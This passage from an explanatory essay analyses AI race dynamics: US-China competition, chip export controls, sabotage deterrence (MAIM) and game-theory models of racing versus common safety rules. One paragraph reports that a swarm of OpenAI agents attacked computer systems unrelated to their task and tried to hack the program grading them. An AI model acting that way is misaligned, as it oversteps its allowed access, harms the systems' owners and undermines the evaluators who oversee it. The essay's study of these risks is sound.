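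The cheap assets might not go to newcomers either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that after a railway-style crash, the dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Low prices for customers might then last only until the survivors had bought their competitors.

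## Does rivalry with China change the answer?

The race argument could fail for OpenAI against Anthropic and still hold for the United States against China. A company that loses a commercial race loses money, and its investors can buy shares in the winner. A country can't offset its loss that way if its rival gains overwhelming military power, and no court has the power to enforce a bargain between the two countries.

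### The case for racing China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the national argument in 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

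Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. The arithmetic roughly works for the longer leads. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years at last century's pace, but a six-month lead equals only five. For six months to match the coalition's lead, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as it did in the last century. Aschenbrenner does think "mere months" could be decisive, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, so the national argument depends on recursive self-improvement as heavily as the commercial one does.

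A country also has to build new weapons before it can use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build them quickly, but his case that even the shortest leads could be decisive relies partly on hacking, which needs no factory. In hacking, a small lead plausibly matters already. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws as a glimpse of the growing stakes between the US and China. If a rival can find flaws that a government can't, that government is exposed until its own models catch up or someone else repairs the software.

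The most alarming claim is that a lead of a couple of years would defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and mass-produced interceptors could shoot down the rest. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Nobody can test either view yet, but the closest precedent slightly favours the sceptics. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union, helped by spies, built its own.

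Aschenbrenner also fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot police and soldiers would not join a coup. He wants democracies to have a long enough lead to use some of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment. The measured American lead of roughly four to eight months would barely be long enough for such a pause.

### Chips and allies

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips, so he thought the outcome of the race depended on whether China got them too.

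Dario Amodei argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI. He thought China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time. He said it was possible that AI that helped build better AI would turn their temporary lead into a lasting one. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has a commercial interest in export controls, although he denied that they were a way to avoid competition.

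In a Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue for building data centres in allied countries. They argue that the countries hosting data centres will influence who controls AI and what values it reflects, and that authoritarian governments, which tend to hide failures, would make catastrophic accidents more likely if they led in AI. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

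On this reasoning, a data centre in Finland can serve the purpose as well as one in Texas, and it makes no difference which American company owns it. The argument also makes it harder to choose sites for speed alone, because the United Arab Emirates, which is near the top of the paper's ranking of places to build, is not a democracy.

### How hard is China racing?

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast that China's top internet firms would invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15% to 20% of the American hyperscalers' total. By September 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's expected $140 billion to $165 billion from China's leading technology companies, against more than $785 billion from six American ones, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to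 trail US peers* (2026). BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium Group estimate for 2025, and Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?* estimates total spending since 2022.

| Estimate | What it covers | American spending for each Chinese dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen Investments | AI infrastructure since 2022 | $13 |
| Rhodium Group, cited by BOFIT | Data centres in 2025 | About $10 |
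| Goldman Sachs | Forecast for 2026, made in November 2025 | $5 to $7 |
| Moody's, reported by Caixin Global | Forecast for 2026, made in September 2026 | $5 to $6 |

Aberdeen's ratio is probably too high. Aberdeen puts China's spending over the whole period at $67 billion, but Moody's estimates about $65 billion for 2025 alone. Aberdeen also warns that company figures may understate China's spending.

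Comparing spending in dollars also overstates the difference in what the two countries build, because land and construction are cheaper in China. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of data centre capacity and China had 28, a ratio of less than two to one. The International Energy Agency expects the United States to have 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030, which would be a larger gap but a smaller ratio. Power capacity doesn't reflect chip quality, however, and by Parrack's figure the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

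China's official plans also put less emphasis on being first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The initiative focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. A state project to build AGI would need centralised compute, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and AGI.

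But China's low spending may be due more to constraints than to choice. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* attributes it to scarce chips, price wars and slow adoption, which keep profits low and leave less to invest. Alibaba's cloud margin is expected to be 9.2% in 2027, less than a quarter of Amazon's. Goldman Sachs adds that China's top chatbots are all free. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, even if the government's plans leave it out.

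Recent figures support the view that Chinese companies would spend more if they could. Tencent's capital expenditure rose 176% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, Baidu's nearly tripled, and in August Alibaba planned to sell $10.2 billion in shares to fund its AI strategy. Moody's still expects weaker profits and more expensive financing to hold them back.

Whichever explanation is right, the comparison is a problem for the race argument. American companies spend at least five times as much as Chinese ones and are several months ahead. If spending more were an efficient way to gain a lead, their lead should be longer.

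### A story that serves its tellers

Some critics think American companies partly invented the race. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The article recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same warning against a California bill that would have required safety tests.

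Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies, usually ones that suit them. Anthropic wants to stop chip sales to China so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America will win by selling them. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had urged the country to build.

A vested interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The more serious objection is that the story of a race could come true because people believe it. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" for this reason. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. American officials would announce a race for dominance, Chinese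 officials would conclude that they had to compete, and their response would confirm the original warning.

The direct evidence for this loop is thin. In the summer of 2025, the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in the first line of an AI plan. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. That is one person's account, and the rise in Chinese spending since then has ordinary commercial explanations too. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the literature and finds that many critics make the same complaints about exaggeration and commercial interest, but it adds no new test of those complaints.

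Supporters of racing answer that American restraint would not make China trustworthy. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and uses state power to favour its own companies. Even a race that began as a misunderstanding is hard for one side to leave. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, every public claim that the next six months will decide the world's future makes those months more dangerous.

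### Inventing first or using first

The race argument assumes that power comes from having the best model. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, objects that AI has no endpoint like the first atomic bomb or the moon landing. It argues that countries gain from AI by getting useful tools into factories, classrooms and armed forces.

Slow adoption can easily cancel a short lead. Suppose the leader develops a capability six months before its rival but takes three years to put it into military service, while the rival takes two. The rival will have it in service six months before the leader. Faster procurement would then help the leader more than a better model. RAND, the American research organisation, argues that countries that lose the race to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they better withstand the accidents and disruption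 it causes.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems could be decisive even before anyone deployed them widely, by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in that case. For most other military and economic uses, organisations take much longer than that to change how they work.

### Cheaper ways to protect a lead

A country can increase its relative advantage by building more or by limiting what its rival gets. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one. To double the ratio, America can build nine more units or hold China to half a unit. By Moody's figures, that means either spending roughly another $785 billion or blocking about $75 billion of Chinese investment. With blocking, American chipmakers lose sales and officials have to catch smugglers, but those costs would have to reach hundreds of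 billions of dollars to match the cost of doubling the build-out.

Amodei argues that export controls also get easier to enforce as the value of the trade grows. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. Some were legal, the company had probably bought others before a ban, and smugglers had very likely brought in the rest. He writes that it is possible to hide $1 billion of trade but much harder to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

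The main objection is that controls give China's chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips. Foreign chips used to account for 50% to 75% of Chinese companies' capital expenditure. Goldman Sachs reports that these companies are shifting to domestic chips, although its figures don't separate the effect of the controls from other causes. Controls may therefore provide several years of advantage but leave a stronger rival industry afterwards, which is more acceptable to someone who expects the decisive moment soon than to someone who expects it in 2045.

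Better security against theft has fewer drawbacks. Aschenbrenner thought that America's lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but that China could steal it. If a spy copied methods worth a tenfold increase in computing power, the leader would need ten times as many chips to restore its advantage. Guarding the methods would be far cheaper. A thief who took the finished model would get the benefit of the whole training run, so if security is poor, spending more on training also helps the rival.

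Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". A stolen model still needs chips to run, so chip controls and laboratory security are more useful together than apart.

### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a lead in AI could be decisive, pursuing one is dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose for good has a motive to attack. This is the danger in Schmidt's TED story. The rival could corrupt the leader's training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Each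 side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt.

The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. A rival gains from sabotage if:

p × q × D > r × W

Here p is the chance that the leader's project would end in domination, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and D is the harm of being dominated. The chance that sabotage starts a war is r, and W is the harm of that war. Suppose the rival thinks war and domination are equally bad, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of working and a 10% chance of starting a war. It should then sabotage the project if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. A leader who persuades everyone that its lead will soon be permanent raises the rival's estimate of p, which gives the rival more reason to sabotage the project.

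Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is an easy target because it depends on a fragile supply of chips and on huge data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

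Wildeford and Delaney mainly object that AI lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, so a rival never knows which one should trigger an attack. Developers may conceal their progress. A damaged project can move to another data centre, which lowers q. A rival's threat to attack may also not be credible, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which raises the expected harm from war. MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, likewise finds in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor.

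Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is pre-emptive, so it doesn't depend on surviving an attack and retaliating. They also draw a red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. They say most projections have this process taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to interrupt it. They add that even vague red lines can deter, as seems to happen with cyberattacks on America's power grid.

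The evidence of 2026 makes the red line look less clear. AI has taken on a growing share of Anthropic's research under human supervision, and outsiders can't see when that becomes full autonomy. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's public assessment, so a foreign government would have to rely on spies and guesswork. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes another strong objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead.

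Deterrence also conflicts with the case for better security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects secure against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid security measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory that Chinese agents can sabotage is probably also one they can steal from. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts this, and counts model theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

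MAIM may therefore be too unreliable to keep the peace, but it still weakens the case for racing. Even a modest chance of attack lowers the value of a bid for dominance and makes a bigger data centre a more tempting target. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on withstanding whatever a rival's AI can do, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Such defences would keep some of their value whoever came first.

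### What national security can justify

Companies ignore national security benefits that they can't charge for, which is a sound economic reason for some public spending. An AI developer bears only part of the harm if China steals its model, so it will probably spend too little on protecting it. A government could pay the difference or require the protection by law. Public money could also pay for enforcing chip controls, repairing vulnerable software or helping allies build data centres. Officials can compare the costs of these measures.

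Unlimited private spending is much harder to defend on these grounds. If American companies spent an extra 10% in 2026, or about $79 billion, and put all of it into larger training runs, they would reach a given level of training compute only about three weeks sooner, because frontier training compute already grows about fivefold a year. In practice, much of the money would go to serving customers and some to overtaking other American companies, which extends the country's lead only if the frontier itself moves faster.

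Gaining three weeks could be worth $79 billion if superintelligence were about to arrive and the United States and China were nearly level. A government that believed this could pay for the time openly, after checking whether better security or tighter chip controls would gain more time for less money. A company is poorly placed to make that judgement for the country, because it also benefits from beating a competitor in San Francisco.

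## If the technology is dangerous, does the race favour speed?

A company that builds AI quickly can put everyone at risk, including its competitors. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the economic damage was minimal, but that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

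If the technology is dangerous, a developer that speeds up creates a shared hazard, a risk that all developers and the public bear. Suppose that going faster earns a company $5 billion but adds one percentage point to the chance of a $2 trillion disaster, and that $200 billion of the damage would fall on the company itself. The company's expected loss is $2 billion, less than its gain, so it speeds up even though the expected loss to everyone is $20 billion.

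Some people who fear the technology argue that the danger makes it more important to stay ahead, even though a shared danger seems like a reason for all developers to slow down.

### A careful developer in front

Amodei founded Anthropic on a version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful and successful company publishes safety techniques that other companies adopt, and attracts talented people they want to hire. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

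Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that a leading company has more influence but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By his account, the method still works to some extent from behind, so it is a reason to be near the front, and a company that fell a few months behind would lose only some of its influence. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

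In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself. The objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because outsiders can't easily check a leader's good intentions, and a company can lose its lead or change its management.

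A careful company could also use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants democracies to do. But it has to keep its lead until testing matters most, which means racing until then and encouraging its rivals to do the same. The lead may also be too short, since the top American companies have been only a few months apart.

### Leaving the lead to someone else

A simpler argument is that if we don't build it, they will. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this as the standard answer to why anyone is still building such a dangerous technology. Amodei also writes that refusing to build AI may leave authoritarian powers to build it.

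Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's would have a 30% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 20%, and it rises to 30% if the careful developer withdraws. But competing may lead both to cut corners to keep up with each other. If that raises their risks to 25% and 35%, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if the careful developer had withdrawn.

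*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing raises the risk, partly because it leaves safety research less chance of succeeding. The paper adds that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is as good a reason to seek an agreement as to race, since an agreement could also prevent that advantage.

Whether danger favours speed depends largely on what rivals would do if one company slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The heads of two leading developers have described different preferences. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, each would rather slow down than race as long as the others also slowed down, so the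 problem is trust and enforcement.

### Compute that piles up during a pause

If developers pause their research while data centre construction continues, they will have far more compute when they resume, and progress could then be sudden. Researchers call this accumulated capacity a compute overhang, and some use it as an argument against any pause.

Gan's model of the race between developers includes this effect. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months. For a given level of AI, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The AI also gets better at research as it improves, and by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the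 start.

At full speed, developers use half of their compute for research and finish the takeoff in 18 months. If they halve that share, they finish in 22.1 months, only about four months later, because they reach each later stage with more chips. By Gan's equations, if every developer instead stopped capability research for the first 12 months, compute would quadruple and the takeoff would then take about 11 months. They would finish after about 23 months, only about five months later than at full speed.

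The overhang therefore makes a pause less effective, but not useless. Developers would still reach every level of capability later than without the pause, and could continue safety research throughout. They could also resume gradually, or governments could limit the supply of chips as well as research. Developers could use their existing chips to serve customers during the pause.

The overhang is also a weak argument for spending more on data centres. It's a reason to use compute as it arrives rather than save it up, but every additional data centre adds to the compute that would accumulate during a pause.

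### What delay costs

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths. For example, if advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, each month of delay would mean about 2.5 million more deaths.

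That is about 0.03% of the people alive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a month's delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the risk by more than 0.03 percentage points. If it would kill one person in a hundred, the delay has to lower the risk by about three percentage points, which is much harder. The case for waiting therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome is and how much a month of work can do to prevent it.

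Amodei thinks that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about more capable ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Hospitals and businesses can also keep finding uses for the models they have, so a delay would postpone only the benefits of better ones.

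### How rivals cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can make developers less careful. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

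Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and doesn't care who wins if e is 0.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If n teams have all chosen safety s, a team that lowers its own by a small amount d gains d/µ in its chance of winning. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the gain is d × s × e/µ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, which it does 1/n of the time, so the cost is d/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

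s = µ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with µ, because a higher µ makes natural differences in capability matter more than the speed teams gain by cutting corners.

If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, the strongest team takes only the precautions it can afford without losing first place. With a lead of Δ over the second team, its safety is Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. At the highest enmity, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of disaster. When µ is 1, the formulas give these average risks:

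| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the danger because teams that are nearly level learn that taking precautions could lose them the race. The model gives some support to using a lead for safety, since a leader far enough ahead takes full precautions. But leads in the model come from luck, and teams can't buy bigger ones. Extra teams can lower the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that didn't need to skip precautions.

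Reducing the prize for winning makes this race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and companies consider the donation 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to about 45%. The companies would have to trust the winner to keep its promise after it had become extremely powerful.

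In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more safety directly reduces speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has companies divide limited resources between safety and speed. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, they put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good.

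In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could be why some executives warn about AI and also spend billions on it. An industry-wide rule would let companies slow down without falling behind.

### Eighteen months or 69

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the baseline, three developers each use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The danger comes from having a model of a given capability and from training a stronger one whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It rises steeply with capability, so three-quarters of it falls in roughly the last three months of a full-speed takeoff.

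Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each level, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger at that level. In the baseline case, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure, so delay lowers the overall risk.

Arriving first makes a developer more likely, but not certain, to win a large commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time. A catastrophe destroys all three developers, whichever one causes it.

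Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. If N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate (how much less the companies value money that comes a month later), k the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and p the prize's share of the industry's total value, the answers are:

common rule: reduction ≥ r

racing developer: reduction ≥ N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

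A common rule delays everyone equally, so no developer falls behind and each loses only by getting the money later. A racing developer that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger but bears the whole loss from its delay, so r is multiplied by N. It also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. With r at 0.25%, k at 0.075 and p at a half, delay under the common rule is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by 0.25% a month, while a racing developer needs a reduction of 8.3% a month.

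| | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every developer also had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the common rule would lower the probability to about 4%.

Even with a research share of 0.06%, developers would end up using about three and a half times as much compute for research as at the start of the full-speed race, because total compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. Gan chose the rule that maximises the companies' combined value and left out the harm to everyone else, so on these assumptions even shareholders would want the industry to take almost six years.

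### One developer slows down

If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this fall is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

Most of that improvement comes from one developer slowing down, which nearly removes one of three equal sources of danger. By Gan's equations, this alone would lower the probability to about 61%, even if the rivals had carried on as before. In the model, all three developers are equally careful, so it doesn't test the fear that restraint leaves development to less careful rivals. If the developer that slowed down had been responsible for only a tenth of the danger, the probability would still be about 71% before any response from the rivals.

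Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about how rivals respond to restraint. In their model, if one company convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and in the baseline, rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint.

Under the same equations, if all three developers paused for 12 months at the start and their compute stopped growing too, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%. If their compute kept growing, the probability would fall to about 52%, so the compute overhang would remove about a third of the pause's benefit.

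### How much the inputs matter

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would use half of their compute for research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that developers are racing this hard, though its comparison with a common rule is still informative.

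| Change to the baseline | Probability of catastrophe in a race | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Full-speed risk is 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 77% | 10% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 66% | 4% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its compute on safety | 54% | 4% |
| Safety research is 25% less productive | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research is 25% more productive | 66% | 5% |
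| Two developers | 53% | 6% |
| Four developers | 81% | 6% |
| A head start matters half as much | 49% | 6% |

The common rule is safer in every row, by 69 percentage points in the baseline but only 21 when the full-speed risk is 25%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%, though the questions were about AI in general rather than a rapid takeoff. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, developers in the model would put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize for being first.

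When developers spend more on safety, they also race faster. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes racing developers increase their research share from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the safety gain. This limits what safety audits can achieve if they let each company set its own pace, as those in the White House accord of September 2026 do.

Gan's most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only lengthen their exposure to the danger, so they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. If AI stays dangerous after that point, the benefit of a slower takeoff depends on how well the lessons learned during it still apply.

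### Can danger slow the race by itself?

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger until the leading company goes beyond what safety researchers can handle. After that, a disaster may end both companies' profits for good.

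Let a be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own progress, b the rate at which its rival's progress reduces it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster jumps to a constant yearly rate once the leader goes too far. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If the risk is below (1 − g) × (a − b), the companies race.
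- If it is between that and (1 − g) × a, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − g) × a, keeping pace with safety is stable and constant racing is not.

Suppose a is 30% a year, b is 26% and g is a half. Each company's profit then grows by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep pace with safety, so they prefer racing together to slowing down together if the risk is below 2% a year. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 15 points of growth. If the risk is between 2% and 15% a year, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but each will race if it expects the other to.

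By this measure, Gan's 75% over 18 months is a yearly rate of 92%, and the 25% case is 19%. Both are above the upper cutoff in this example. The developers in Gan's model race anyway, partly because they can't respond when a rival slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk at once and gives the follower a chance to catch up, after which both can go slowly.

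A pause works only if the companies' models are not already too far ahead of safety research, because existing models stay dangerous until that research catches up. If catching up would take very long, the leader does better to keep racing. Faster safety research strengthens the case for pausing. So does patience, because a patient company gives more weight to the future profits a disaster would destroy.

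*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a company that loses the race suffers from the winner's catastrophe as much as the winner does. Staying out therefore offers no protection, and the danger largely cancels out when a company compares racing with staying out. A greater risk widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good.

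The two results differ because waiting prevents the disaster only if the rival would wait too. If the rival will deploy a dangerous system regardless, a company that waits only loses the prize. So more danger makes companies more cautious only when they believe their caution will change what happens.

### Secrecy and trust

Companies can respond only to what they see, so Fudenberg and Koh include a delay between building a model and revealing it. If companies advance at half speed while doing safety research, one that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. At moderate levels of risk, companies can maintain an understanding to go slowly only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

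In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never restart, and that only further development is dangerous, so stopping removes the risk. Even when two companies see each other's decisions immediately, competition can make them continue for too long. With one set of the paper's example values, a company whose rival had never started would stop when the cumulative risk of disaster reached 44%, while two competitors can continue until it reaches 78%.

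The two rivals eventually stop, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. If each would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, they lose this reassurance and may both continue until disaster is certain. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is too likely to be reckless and never stop.

Better monitoring can also backfire. If companies trust each other only moderately, faster news means each loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too, so both may wait. With still faster monitoring, stopping first becomes safe again.

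Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it mostly helps. In the first model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In the second, companies can use what they learn to reward restraint. In Gan's model, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule if every developer published its discoveries at once, because nobody could get ahead. But real developers publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

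### What the models have in common

In all of these models, private incentives can make companies go faster or take fewer precautions than would be best for them jointly. None of the models measures how dangerous AI is, and each relies on a different simplification:

| Model | Main result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Close rivals cut safety | Teams choose once, and precautions cost speed |
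| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More companies means more danger | Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety |
| Gan | A common rule is far safer than racing | Safety research makes good use of extra time |
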